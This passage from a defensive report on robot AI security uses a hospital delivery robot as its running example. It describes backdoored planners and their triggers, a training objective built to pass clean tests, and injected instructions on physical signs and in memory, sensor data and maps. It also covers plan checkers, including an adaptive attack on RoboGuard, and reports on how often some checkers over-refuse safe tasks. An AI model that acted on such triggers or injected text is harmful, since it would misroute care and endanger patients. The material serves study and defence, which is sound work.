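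The word trigger worked every time in tests on driving decisions with GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2. The knowledge trigger depended on the database search finding the poisoned entry. When the attacker described a rare and specific scene, success rates were 95% to 100%. With a vaguer scene, the search found the entry only 35.5% of the time, although the attack always succeeded once the search found it.

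Scenario triggers averaged 78.2% attack success. The paper's abstract gives a minimum of 65%, but its results include 36% for PaLM 2 on recorded street scenes. In an early version, the GPT-3.5 planner also misbehaved in 96% of situations that only resembled the trigger. Jiao and colleagues trained it on such near misses, which cut that rate to 12% but reduced attack success from 94% to 78%.

Some robots share one large model on a central server, which an attacker may be unable to alter. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), an attack first known as Robo-Troj, instead corrupts the much smaller soft prompt that each robot sends to the server. A soft prompt is a block of trained numbers that adapts the general model to that robot's work. The attacker supplies the data for training the soft prompt or has access to the training process.

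On seven language models, a trigger word made the planner write every step of the malicious plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases. When one soft prompt contained 20 different triggers, the least reliable one worked 98.1% of the time. The attacker can therefore use a different word in each attack, but still has to get it into the task description. In the hospital, the word might be in a free-text note attached to an order. In a demonstration, a real robot arm also carried out one malicious plan with a toy knife and a toy hand, but the researchers did not measure a success rate.

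### Why clean tests prove so little

These attacks barely change how the robot performs ordinary tasks. The BALD figures below are for GPT-3.5, and the MuTRAP figures are for Llama-2-7B.

| Attack and setting | Clean success, no backdoor | Clean success, with backdoor | Attack success | What counted as attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples, household robot | 18% | 16% | 82.5% | The simulated robot performed the action |
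| BALD word trigger, household robot | 40% | 47% | 100% | The planner chose the attacker's action |
| BALD scenario trigger, motorway driving | 100% | 78% | 95.1% | The planner chose the attacker's action |
| BALD knowledge trigger, motorway driving | 100% | 100% | 100% | The planner chose the attacker's action |
| MuTRAP, household robot | 68.8% | 70.7% | 99.9% | The plan contained every malicious step |

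The similarity is deliberate. In simplified form, MuTRAP trains the soft prompt to minimise:

E[L(F(x), y)] + E[L(F(x + trigger), y_bad)]

F is the planner, x is an ordinary command, y is the right plan and y_bad is the malicious one. L measures how far the output is from the intended plan, and E is the average over the training data. The first term is what a buyer measures when testing the planner on normal deliveries, so the attacker is training the planner to pass that test.

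Passing a test is evidence of safety only if a backdoored planner would be less likely to pass it. The two planners' success rates are close, at 68.8% and 70.7%, so the hospital can learn almost nothing from a good result about which planner it has.

The scenario trigger lowered clean accuracy by 22 percentage points, but a buyer would notice the drop only by comparing the model with one given the same training without the backdoor. The backdoored version would look like an improvement on the original GPT-3.5, which scored 68.8% on this test.

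Average success rates can also hide large changes on individual tasks. With the MuTRAP backdoor, Llama-2-7B's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% on working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% on watching television. A buyer who had both versions would see a change, but ordinary retraining can also shift results, so the change alone would not prove that the model had a backdoor.

### Provenance and the search for triggers

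Provenance is a record of where something came from and what evidence supports it. For a planner, it would cover who trained the weights, what data they used, and whether the file has changed since. In their survey of embodied-agent security, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping such records, comparing model versions, and searching for triggers.

A provenance record would reveal that someone had swapped the model file on its way to the hospital, but it wouldn't expose the attacker in BALD, who trained and published the model and whose signature would therefore be genuine. Retraining on the hospital's own clean data might not remove the backdoor either, since the survey cites one that persists through further training.

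Searching for triggers can reveal a backdoor even without the exact phrase, because the backdoor may also respond to words that its maker didn't choose. The exact phrase is nearly impossible to guess, since a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about a billion two-piece triggers. But when Al Nahian and colleagues planted ten triggers chosen by older methods, random words set off the malicious plan up to 71.6% of the time. Anyone who added two or three nonsense words to a command would probably have found the backdoor.

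Their own method reduced this rate to 1.6% with 20 triggers. If that rate applies independently to each word, a tester who tries 200 random words still has a 96% chance of seeing the malicious plan at least once. The test is easy to run, but a backdoor with one or two triggers may give fewer false alarms and so be harder to find this way. More advanced searches look for a strong link between particular words and a fixed output. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that spreading the link over many triggers makes these searches less effective, but they leave a full investigation of defences to later work.

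Another defense is to remove unusual words from each request. In BALD's street-scene test with GPT-3.5, deleting the ten most suspicious words cut the word trigger's success rate from 100% to 24%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 74% to 64% and made each decision take nearly eight times as long. The scenario trigger still worked 76% of the time, because it contains no odd word to remove. Testers cannot list every scene that might be a trigger, so a hospital that buys a planner from an unknown supplier has to limit what the planner can do.

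### Signs that robots obey

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access before the robot enters service, but a visitor can tape a sign to a wall at any time. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, may read the sign correctly and then follow it as if it were the nurse's instruction.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on models that control drones and vehicles. The attacker in this study can't touch the vehicle or its software, but knows its task and standing instructions and can test signs on the model in advance. The attack searches for wording, colour, size and position that work across many views of a scene, because the attacker can't know exactly which image the camera will take.

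The highest success rates were 95.5% for a drone tracking an object, 81.8% for a driving model and 72.8% for a drone choosing where to land, all in simulation. Signs also worked at least 87% of the time on a real robotic vehicle. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the written decision the attacker wanted, so these rates don't measure crashes.

The appearance of a sign can affect whether an attack works. In one example, a driving model based on GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians even though somebody was holding up a one-word sign telling it to go, but it drove on when the same word was in different colours. A filter that judges only the meaning of the text would treat both signs alike.

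In *CHAI*, the attacker wants the robot to make a wrong decision about its own task. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) instead uses writing in the surroundings to make robots accept harmful requests, which it calls indirect environmental jailbreaks. On six vision-language models, the attack succeeded 2.5 times as often as the best direct jailbreak, or about 75% of the time against 30%. That direct jailbreak, BadRobot's neutrally worded request, had done better in its developers' own tests, so the comparison depends heavily on the models and tasks. The researchers behind the new attack also created the test set, and they report that current defences fail to stop the attack.

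### What a text may change

Looking for malicious language won't reliably stop attacks through signs, because a harmful sign can be polite. A notice beside the lift reading "Ward 3 deliveries: please use room 3.07 today" would mean the same thing whether the ward sister or a thief had put it up. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot must separate authority by source, so that it knows both what a piece of text means and what that text is allowed to modify.

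The robot can't simply ignore writing, since it needs to find wards and avoid wet floors. The hospital could instead decide in advance what each source may affect:

| Source | What it may change | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse with a verified login | The destination, if it fits the prescription | Safety rules |
| Prescription record | Which box belongs to which bed | The robot's route |
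| Sign in the corridor | The route | The destination or the box |
| Stored note about past deliveries | The preferred route or waiting place | The destination, the box or safety rules |
| Laser scanner | Where the obstacles are | Anything in the order |

Under these rules, a "wet floor" sign can send robot A down another corridor, but the notice about room 3.07 can only prompt a question to the dispatcher. An attacker could still cause a delay by putting wet-floor signs in every corridor.

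Writing the rules into the planner's standing instructions is a weak way to enforce them, because the same model still reads the order and the sign together and may follow the sign. It would be safer to keep the destination in a field that only the order system can write. A separate program would read signs and could report only whether a corridor is open or closed. A deceptive sign might make this program report the wrong status, but the program could not name a new destination.

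Other proposed defences include hiding all text in the camera image and asking a second time before acting on that text. Hiding all text also removes information the robot may need, such as wet-floor signs and the numbers on ward doors.

### Documents and memories

A note stored in a robot's memory can affect every later job, whereas a sign affects the robot only while the camera can see it. Suppose a visitor falsely tells robot A that the main entrance to Ward 3 has closed and that deliveries should go to the side room. If the robot saves this as experience, it may retrieve the note whenever somebody orders a delivery to Ward 3, even if that person's request is innocent. In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues list repeated unsafe behaviour and a long-term loss of reliability as the dangers of memory poisoning.

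Attacks of this kind already exist for software agents. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes AgentPoison, which corrupts an agent's long-term memory or the database it searches, and TrojanRAG, which plants a backdoor through the retrieval process. It also reports an attack on the search component, in which grammatical errors in a query make it return misinformation.

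Deleting the original note may not undo the damage. Many agents condense their memories into summaries or turn them into reusable plans. If robot A has condensed twenty delivery notes into "Ward 3 prefers the side room", the false claim remains after an engineer deletes the visitor's sentence. Each summary would need a list of its source notes so that the hospital could delete or rebuild everything that depended on the false note.

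Researchers have rarely studied memory attacks on robots. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, only two directly concerned memory, retrieved documents or examples. They caution that such counts measure research attention, not how likely an attack is. A hospital can't conclude from the small number of published attacks that its robots' memories are safe.

### Text, sound and laser readings

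*RIPA* (2026) shows that a defence can cover some inputs and miss another. A language model directed a simulated wheeled robot that was supposed to drive to zone A. The attacker tried to send it to zone B instead, and an attack counted as successful only if the robot moved there in the simulator.

False instructions could reach the model through visible writing, speech or the robot's lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Character-recognition software turned the writing into text, and speech-recognition software transcribed the speech. For the lidar, the attacker published false readings on the robot's internal network, and another program converted them into a description of the surroundings for the model.

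The defence was a firewall that combined fixed rules with a check of the text's meaning. It inspected the written and spoken inputs, which arrived as user messages. The software put the lidar description of the room directly in the system prompt, the part of the input reserved for the operator's standing instructions, so the description bypassed the firewall and had the same authority as those instructions.

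The hospital could check for this design error without running an attack. Engineers can list everything that goes into the system prompt and move the sensor data out of it. The readings could still be false, but the model would no longer receive them as instructions.

*RIPA* tested its basic attacks with three versions of the injected text, running each 100 times on every model. The researchers set the models to always choose the most probable output, so repeated runs with the same input should give nearly the same answer. The 300 runs per model are therefore closer to a test of three messages than of 300 attacks, and they provide little evidence about how other wordings would perform.

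### The storeroom called Ward 3

An attacker who can alter the world state doesn't need to give the robot an instruction at all. Suppose robot A's map lists Ward 3 at position (40, 12) and a storeroom at (40, 30), in metres. The attacker changes the entry for Ward 3 to (40, 30). The nurse orders the antibiotic, and the planner produces:

*go to pharmacy → collect box 12 → go to Ward 3 → hand over box 12*

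This plan is identical to the one it would have produced with a correct map. The optimiser looks up Ward 3 and finds a smooth path to the storeroom that avoids every trolley. On arrival, the robot's position matches the entry for Ward 3, so the condition for "hand over" is true. If the hospital lets robots leave boxes in unattended lockers, robot A puts the antibiotic in a locker and reports that it has delivered box 12 to Ward 3. The dispatcher closes the job, and the false report becomes part of the world state.

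As with the relabelled box earlier, a filter would find no harmful word. A planner that follows its instructions more faithfully will reach the storeroom more reliably. Liu and colleagues distinguish the integrity of facts from the integrity of instructions, and point out that a verifier can work perfectly and still approve a bad plan if the state it relies on is false.

Many of the false records in the *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* experiments led to plans that the robot couldn't finish. The storeroom avoids this problem because the robot can drive there and already knows how to hand over a box. An attacker who knows the building can choose a false record that the robot can act on.

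A false entry for a precondition can make the robot plan as if somebody had scanned the box, or as if staff had cleared an isolation room for entry. False feedback can make it repeat or skip a delivery. The survey found only four attack studies that directly targeted the world state, compared with eight defence studies that covered it. It notes that researchers use the state to judge safety more often than they examine how an attacker could corrupt it.

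### Checking one source against another

Robot A could compare its map with an electronic tag on the ward door before handing over the box. If an altered map led it to the storeroom instead, the tag would be missing or wrong, and the robot would call for help. The attacker would then have to change both the map and the tag. The tag should only be able to stop a delivery, because if it could also change the destination, the attacker could redirect the robot with a false tag.

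Such checks help only if the sources are independent. If the map and the tag readings reach the planner over the same network, an attacker who can publish false messages on it may be able to forge both. The lidar channel in *RIPA* had this weakness because its readings came from a network the attacker could write to. As with messages between robots, signatures would stop only attackers without a valid signing key.

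Sources sometimes disagree even when no one has tampered with them. Suppose the robot makes five comparisons per delivery and each gives a false alarm 1% of the time. About 4.9% of deliveries would stop needlessly, or roughly five a day if the hospital makes 100. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to approve stopped deliveries without checking them. The hospital could reserve the strictest checks for drugs and let a robot carrying clean towels continue after a minor mismatch.

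A robot can't check every fact with a second sensor. A camera can read the label on a sealed box but can't see whether the right drug is inside. If the pharmacy record and the label are both wrong, only a pharmacist who opens the box, or an earlier check during packing, can reveal the mistake. Liu and colleagues present consistency checks on world state and records of where each fact came from as long-term goals.

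### Tracing the inputs

To find these weaknesses in its own system, the hospital can start with a finished plan and work backwards. For each step, engineers list the goal it serves, the objects and places it names, and the conditions that must be true before it runs. Then they list everyone and everything that can change each item. For the antibiotic delivery, part of the result might be:

| Item | What can alter it | What could confirm it |
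|---|---|---|
| Goal: take the box to Ward 3 | The order terminal, the planner, stored notes, text on signs | The nurse's original order and the prescription |
| Identity: which place is Ward 3 | Anyone who can edit the map or send map updates | A tag on the ward door |
| Identity: which box is for bed 12 | The pharmacy database, the shelf label, the camera software | Barcode scans at the shelf and the bedside |
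| Precondition: somebody has scanned the box | The scan log, or a summary that the planner writes | The scanner's own record |
| Precondition: the corridor is clear | Signs, the lidar, reports from robot B | A second sensor on robot A |

The planner belongs in every row whose information it can rewrite, because a backdoor in its weights could change that information. The hospital can reduce the number of such rows by passing the box number and destination directly from the order system to the robot's controls. The planner would still choose the order of the steps, but it could no longer swap box 12 for box 21.

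The trace also has to go back to the first source. The text of a sign may pass into a camera caption, then a stored note, and finally a summary that the planner treats as fact. If the summary has more authority than the sign, an attacker only has to wait for the sign's text to reach it. Each copy should therefore keep the limits of its original source, so that a summary based on a corridor sign can still change the robot's route but can't change the stored location of Ward 3.

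## Checking a plan before the robot runs it (2023–2026)

A jailbreak, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake may corrupt robot A's next plan even if the hospital knows every input to the planner. The hospital can therefore add a plan checker, a separate component that accepts or rejects each plan the language model proposes before the robot runs it.

Checking is also easier than planning, because a checker doesn't have to interpret the nurse's command or find a route to the pharmacy. It can be a short program that doesn't take the command as input, in which case no wording of the command can change how it evaluates a plan. The checker needs a standard, which can be a set of formal rules, the judgement of a second language model, or a mixture of the two.

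### From a rule in words to a verdict

Suppose the hospital has the rule "Don't hand over box 12 before somebody has scanned it." An engineer first writes it in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

¬handed_over(box 12) W scanned(box 12)

The sign ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". The robot must not deliver the box until somebody scans it, and must never deliver it if nobody does. The stricter operator U, "until", would also require the scan to happen eventually, so a cancelled delivery would break the rule. G means "always", and F means "at some point from now on".

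The rule uses two predicates, which are statements about the world that are true or false at each moment. Before the robot moves, the checker predicts their values from the known effects of each action. It then feeds those values to an automaton, a small state machine built from the formula. This automaton has three states: waiting for a scan, scanned, and rule broken.

| Action | Scanned? | Handed over? | Verdict |
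|---|---|---|---|
| Go to pharmacy | No | No | Accept |
| Collect box 12 | No | No | Accept |
| Go to Ward 3 | No | No | Accept |
| Hand over box 12 | No | Yes | Reject |

The planner can then repair the plan by adding "scan box 12" after the second step, but it needs a description of what went wrong. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, argue that if software merely blocks an action, the planner is likely to pick a similar one, because its input hasn't changed. Their system therefore has a language model explain the violation to the planner. In one example, the planner proposes walking to the bathroom and is told that it must enter the living room first. It then proposes the living room and is told that it must enter the bedroom before that. Its third attempt satisfies both rules.

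Some rules can be broken only at the end of a plan. "If you open the drug cupboard, close it later" becomes G(open → F ¬open), and the checker can reject a violation only when the planner tries to finish with the cupboard open. This form of logic doesn't measure time, so an attacker who keeps adding errands could keep the cupboard open for an hour without breaking the rule. The hospital would need a rule that sets a deadline or forbids the robot from leaving the room while the cupboard is open.

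### Bleach in a coffee cup

A harmful plan may consist of steps that are each acceptable. *PROTEA* gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee, with unrelated household work in between. The obvious rule is "never serve from a contaminated vessel":

G ¬(serve_from(cup) ∧ contaminated(cup))

The formula is correct, but it will stop nothing unless some part of the software sets "contaminated" to true. A checker that tracks only where things are would see an ordinary cup:

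| Action | State with positions only | State that also records contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Pour bleach into cup | Cup on counter | Cup on counter, contaminated |
| Move cup to table | Cup on table | Cup on table, contaminated |
| Serve coffee from cup | Accept | Reject |

To fill in the last column, an engineer has to state that pouring a toxic liquid into a vessel contaminates it and that washing makes it clean again. The rules also have to track contamination from one vessel to the next. In another plan from the same paper, the robot pours detergent into a glass and then empties the glass into a coffee maker. A rule that marks only vessels filled directly from a detergent bottle would leave the coffee maker marked as clean.

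Temporal logic can supply some of this memory. The engineer could write a rule that once bleach is in the cup, nobody may serve from it until someone has washed it. This rule needs no "contaminated" predicate, but the state still has to show that the bleach went in, and each combination of liquid and vessel needs its own rule, so five cleaning products and 20 vessels would take 100 rules. The seven predicates in Yang and colleagues' household tests covered the robot's location and whether objects were open, switched on, held, touched, or on or in something else. They could express that bleach was in a cup, but not that someone had washed the cup. If somebody has relabelled the bleach as water, both versions of the rule will let the robot serve the coffee.

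### Four systems

Safety Chip, by Yang and colleagues, is the closest of the four to classical formal checking. People write rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert verifies the translation. The checker then examines each action before the robot takes it.

The researchers tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. With verified rules, the robot never broke one. With unverified translations of the rules, it obeyed them in 94% of runs that involved handling objects. Task completion also fell from 98% to 88%, because a mistranslated rule can forbid something the task requires. The design almost guaranteed the perfect score with verified rules. The rules were correct and the simulator supplied correct values for every predicate, so the system could block every forbidden action. The result confirms that the software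 works but doesn't show how well it would work in a building with bad sensors.

A long list of rules in the prompt is a poor substitute for a checker. On a real robot dog with two tasks and up to ten rules, a planner given the rules only in its prompt obeyed all of them 75% of the time when there were fewer than five, and never when there were more than five.

*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) uses rules written in logical notation, but a language model applies them, so there is no automaton or proof. The model first checks the command at the societal, organisational and individual levels. If the command passes, the model lists the conditions that must hold before, during and after each action, and later compares the generated program with that list.

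SafePlan tested its first stage on 127 safe and 494 unsafe commands. The stage cut acceptance of unsafe commands from between 61% and 86%, depending on the language model, to between 6% and 8%, but it also cut acceptance of safe commands from 100% to between 57% and 71%. If a hospital's orders were as hard to judge as the test commands, the stage would reject 29 to 43 of every 100 legitimate deliveries. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models tested, did worse on assistive tasks, the category closest to hospital work, and still accepted 28.9% of the unsafe ones.

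A second test used 18 tasks that often make planners write faulty programs. It counted a correctly blocked program as a success, so one version scored 100% on a group of six tasks without carrying out any of them. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of fault detection, but not of task completion.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which lets engineers supply a few general rules instead of writing one for every room. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. A language model uses these rules and the robot's current map to write specific formulas, such as "never go to region 1". This model doesn't receive the user's command, so a jailbreak in the command can't reach it directly. An automaton then checks the planner's proposed plan against the formulas. In one test,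 the robot could explore at first because the map contained no people. After the robot found a person, the model added a rule against driving at them.

In simulation, the RoboPAIR jailbreak got an unsafe plan through in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, and RoboGuard let all the safe tasks through. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the checking stage always enforces the formulas it receives. The proof doesn't cover whether those formulas are correct, and the failures came from incorrect formulas. In some tests, the model writing the formulas had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step first, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

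*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a later system from the group behind SafePlan. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. Other software looks for a human-written template that fits each hazard. A fixed procedure then rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, defers if important information is missing or no template fits, and otherwise authorises it. The templates also produce a contract of conditions for the plan. Software checks the plan against this contract in advance, gives the planner a limited number of attempts to fix it, and monitors the same conditions while the robot works. If a condition is violated, the robot halts and the planner can't restart it.

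The four systems therefore put their trust in different places:

| System | What it checks | Who writes the rules | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | Each action | People, with expert verification of the formal version | The expert and the predicate values |
| SafePlan | The command, then the program | Researchers wrote the general layers, and a language model adds conditions for each task | The language model throughout |
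| RoboGuard | The plan | People write general rules, and a language model makes them specific | That model and the map |
| SafeGate | The command, the plan and each action | People write hazard templates | The model's list of hazards, the templates and the state |

Their results come from different tests, so the rows below describe each system separately and don't rank them:

| System and comparison | Unsafe behaviour | Safe tasks |
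|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip with verified rules, against the same planner without rules | Runs that broke a rule: 70% → 0% | Completed: 94% → 98% |
| SafePlan on GPT-4o, against GPT-4o with ordinary instructions | Commands accepted: 74.3% → 6.3% | Accepted: 100% → 61.4% |
| RoboGuard under RoboPAIR attack, against the same planner unguarded | Attacks that succeeded: 92.3% → 2.3% | Allowed: 100% → 100% |
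| SafeGate, against GPT-4o asked for a verdict directly | Commands authorised: 0% → 0% | Authorised: 51.8% → 92.8% |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, but GPT-4o also authorised none when simply asked for a verdict. SafeGate let through far more of the safe commands than GPT-4o did. Zero out of 100 is also compatible with a true rate of about 3% for authorising unsafe commands, and neither the benchmark nor the simulation included jailbreaks.

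In SafeGate's benchmark, RoboGuard authorised 39% of unsafe commands and only 74.7% of safe ones. In the *RoboJailBench* retest described earlier, jailbreaks succeeded against it 31% to 94% of the time. Both failure rates are far above the 2.3% its own developers measured. The tests differ in what they count, but a simpler reason to expect the gap is that RoboGuard's three general rules fitted the seven kinds of harm in its own experiments well, while the later benchmarks contained many other kinds of hazard. SafeGate had the same advantage in its own benchmark, since its developers wrote both the first templates and the benchmark.

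### PROTEA and the HarmPlan data

PROTEA uses a language model's general knowledge to recognise harmful plans, without rules written in advance. It is designed to handle the many irrelevant objects in a house and harmful steps that may be far apart in the plan. For comparison, Yang and colleagues' simulated homes held 105 objects on average.

The first stage removes objects irrelevant to the plan. For the bleach example, it would keep the bleach, the cup, the table and the coffee. A language model acting as judge then receives the first action, the remaining objects and the history so far, and decides whether the action is malicious. If it is, the robot stops. If not, a second call to a language model works out how the action changes the objects, and the software stores the result, such as the cup now containing bleach, in an external memory. The judge receives that record when the robot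 is about to serve coffee, however many harmless steps have come in between.

Filtering can itself hide a hazard from the judge. Suppose a sheet of paper is lying on a stove and the plan consists only of "switch on stove". A filter that keeps only the objects named in the plan would remove the paper, so the judge would not detect the fire hazard.

To test the method, the developers built HarmPlan from 750 ordinary household plans. They devised 91 harmful behaviours in six categories: fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, loss of important items, and poisoning or contamination. Fifty of the behaviours were direct, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on, and took four to six actions. The other 41 caused harm indirectly and took six to 13 actions. In easy plans, the harmful actions came in one block at the beginning or end. Two to four harmless steps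 separated the harmful actions in medium plans, and five or more separated them in hard plans. The developers ran the finished plans in a simulator to confirm that a robot could carry them out.

They compared PROTEA with two simpler variants. One gave the judge the whole plan and every object at once, and the other gave it the whole plan with the irrelevant objects removed. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were really malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged. For three of the six judges, the results were:

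| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

PROTEA made these judges raise many more false alarms, while they detected about as many malicious plans as before. We calculate from the precision and recall that the number of harmless plans flagged roughly doubled with GPT-4o-mini, rose almost sixfold with Grok-3-mini and rose more than eightfold with GPT-OSS-120B. A judge that sees one action at a time lacks the context needed to explain that action. These judges flagged a robot for switching a light on again, and treated throwing away clean towels as malicious when it was only wasteful.

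LLaMA3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4 had the opposite problem. When given the whole plan, 90% to 92% of the plans they flagged were malicious, but they detected only 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7% of the malicious plans, and did worse when the harmful steps were further apart. For these models, removing irrelevant objects raised recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans, and the full method gave the best results. The paper suggests that the stronger judges had more safety training or better step-by-step reasoning, but its authors can't confirm how suppliers trained the models.

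On these figures, changing the judge affects detection more than changing the procedure does. Grok-3-mini detected 95.5% of malicious plans in a single call. PROTEA makes two calls for every safe action, so a 20-step plan takes about 40 calls, or 40 seconds at an assumed one second each. The robot could start moving after the first few calls, but if PROTEA then stopped it at the coffee step, the bleach would already be in the cup. Because a language model predicts the effect of each action, a hospital could run the whole loop before the robot sets off, if it accepts the delay.

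HarmPlan has a more basic limit for hospitals, because high recall on it is little evidence that a checker would catch an attack that sends box 12 to the wrong ward. HarmPlan inserts harm into ordinary plans, and the result is often obviously strange, such as a mobile phone in a bin. Taking a box to the wrong ward fits none of the six categories and looks exactly like an ordinary delivery.

### Written rules or a model's judgement

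Formal rules work best at preventing wrong deliveries. The rule "Hand over a box only in the ward named in its prescription" needs one line of logic and two records, and it gives the same answer every time. When such a rule stops a delivery, the checker can identify the step and condition that failed. An engineer can also prove that, if the records are correct, no plan that breaks the rule will pass.

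The proof covers only the rules that somebody thought to write. If a hospital wrote 50 rules about drugs and wards but none about throwing away phones, a formal checker would approve a plan to put a phone in a bin. A model judge might catch it, but HarmPlan shows that this depends on the type of harm, with all six judges doing worst on loss of important items. Throwing something away is a normal household action, and its harm depends on what the thing is worth to its owner.

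Systems in which a language model writes or selects the rules fall between the two. They cover more situations than a fixed list, but their guarantee applies only to the steps after the model's output. SafeGate's decision procedure is fixed and predictable, yet it authorises a command by default when the model reports no hazard and no missing information. When Obi and colleagues tested it on ambiguous commands, such as one to bring a bottle with unstated contents, SafeGate asked for more information about only 28.3% of them.

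False alarms are a serious problem for model judges, though the rate depends on how the judges are used. In the SafeGate benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash deferred a decision on 79.5% of the safe commands. A judge's precision also depends on the share of plans that are malicious. If half the plans in a test are malicious, a judge with a 7% false-alarm rate can look precise. In a hospital with 100 genuine deliveries a day and perhaps one attack a year, the same judge would stop seven genuine deliveries a day, and practically every alarm would be false.

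A planner and a judge may also fail on the same cases. Suppose attacks produce a harmful plan 10% of the time and the judge misses 5% of harmful plans. If the two errors are unrelated, 0.5% of attacks get through, but if the judge tends to miss the very plans that these attacks produce, the figure could approach 10%. RoboGuard's tests used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the formulas. RoboGuard keeps the user's command away from the instance that writes the formulas, which protects it from a persuasive command but not from anything that GPT-4o fails to understand in either role. A backdoor in weights that the planner and judge share could also affect both.

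Combining the methods looks better than choosing one. The hospital could use formal rules for everything it can state exactly, and add a model judge that can reject a plan but cannot approve one that the rules reject. The judge would still raise false alarms, so the hospital might use it only for unusual plans and check routine deliveries with the rules alone.

All these systems still depend on correct information about the world. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a severely compromised world model would cause safety failures in RoboGuard, and PROTEA's developers assume that the judge has the current state. If the hospital's map labels a storeroom as Ward 3, the one-line rule about prescriptions counts as satisfied when robot A reaches the storeroom.

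### Attackers who know the checker

A security test should allow for an attacker who has studied the defence. Among the developers of these five systems, only Ravichandran and colleagues report having run one. They gave RoboPAIR increasing access to RoboGuard and told it to look for parts of the map that no rule covered:

| What the attacker could see | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as it prepared the attack on the unguarded planner | 2.3% |
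| Whether RoboGuard rejected each attempt | 2.5% |
| Also the robot's map | 2.9% |
| The verdicts, plus the rules, formulas and reasoning | 3.8% |
| All of these | 5.2% |

Each rate comes from 210 attempts, so 5.2% is about 11 successes. The small rise is encouraging because RoboGuard evidently doesn't depend much on secrecy, which is a weak foundation for a defence. But an attacker can keep trying after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 66% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some kinds of harm are always covered and others may not be, but the calculation shows why a terminal should lock after a few rejections.

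Ravichandran and colleagues also report that an adaptive attack used 15 language-model queries, while each RoboGuard check used one query and about 4,300 tokens, the word pieces that models process. They see this as an extra burden on attackers, but it is a light one, because an attacker runs queries only for the attack while the hospital has to run every check.

The test covered attackers who could read the map but not change it. RoboGuard passes the map to its language model as text, including the names of objects and places. Someone who could edit the map might therefore hide an instruction in a name and reach the model, which the design shields from users. An attacker who knew about PROTEA could choose a harm involving an object that PROTEA's filter removes. Both weaknesses are guesses, but they would be easy to test.

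An attacker could also exploit SafeGate's deferrals. SafeGate asks the user for missing information and, when no template fits a hazard, prompts the user to create one. That is sensible in a home, but in a hospital the user may be the visitor who wants the antibiotic. The visitor could answer that the patient has agreed, or write a template that permits the delivery. The question should go to a nurse, and only the staff responsible for the robots should be able to add templates.

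### Testing the checker

The hospital can find gaps in its rules by applying HarmPlan's method to its own delivery plans. Staff take ordinary plans and insert the harms they fear, such as a swapped box, a skipped scan or a robot left in front of a fire door. They count how many of these plans the checker rejects, then run the unchanged plans through it to count the false stops. For each harmful plan that passes, they need to find out whether the rule was missing, the state lacked a predicate for the harm, or the model misjudged the case. Someone who didn't write the rules should write the harmful plans, because people tend to test for the dangers they have already thought of.

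Engineers can test the state by changing one predicate at a time. They take a plan that the checker rejects, set "scanned" to true without a scan, and see whether the plan now passes. If it does, the rule is only as secure as the scan log. They can repeat this for each predicate and use their earlier trace of the inputs to see who could change it. Defence research has instead concentrated on protecting the robot's actions and running software, which account for an especially large share of the 61 defence studies in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

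To assess whether the checker is independent of the planner, the engineers list everything the two share: the language model, its supplier, the map, the network, and the people who can change their settings. Some sharing is unavoidable, since both need the location of Ward 3. But the planner should not be able to edit the rules, respond to the checker's queries or mark a box as scanned. If it can do any of these, an attacker who controls the planner can also get the checker's approval.

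## When an acceptable plan leads to harmful motion (2024–2026)

A plan checker can approve the step "hand over box 12" without any information about how fast the robot will move or where it will hold out the box. The system sets the speed and position after planning but before moving the motors, and in many newer robots a language model supplies some of these values. An attacker who can change them can make the robot hurt a patient even when the plan breaks no rule.

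### From a named step to numbers

Suppose the hospital gives robot A an arm so that it can hand medicine to patients. Before the arm can move, the software has to turn the step into something like this:

*hand over box 12 → move to the bedside, 0.9 m above the floor, at 0.3 m/s, pushing with at most 20 newtons*

This step satisfies the rule "Hand over a box only in the ward named in its prescription" whatever the numbers are. At 1.2 m/s, the arm and box would have 16 times as much kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. At a height of 1.3 metres, the box might reach a seated patient's face instead of their hands.

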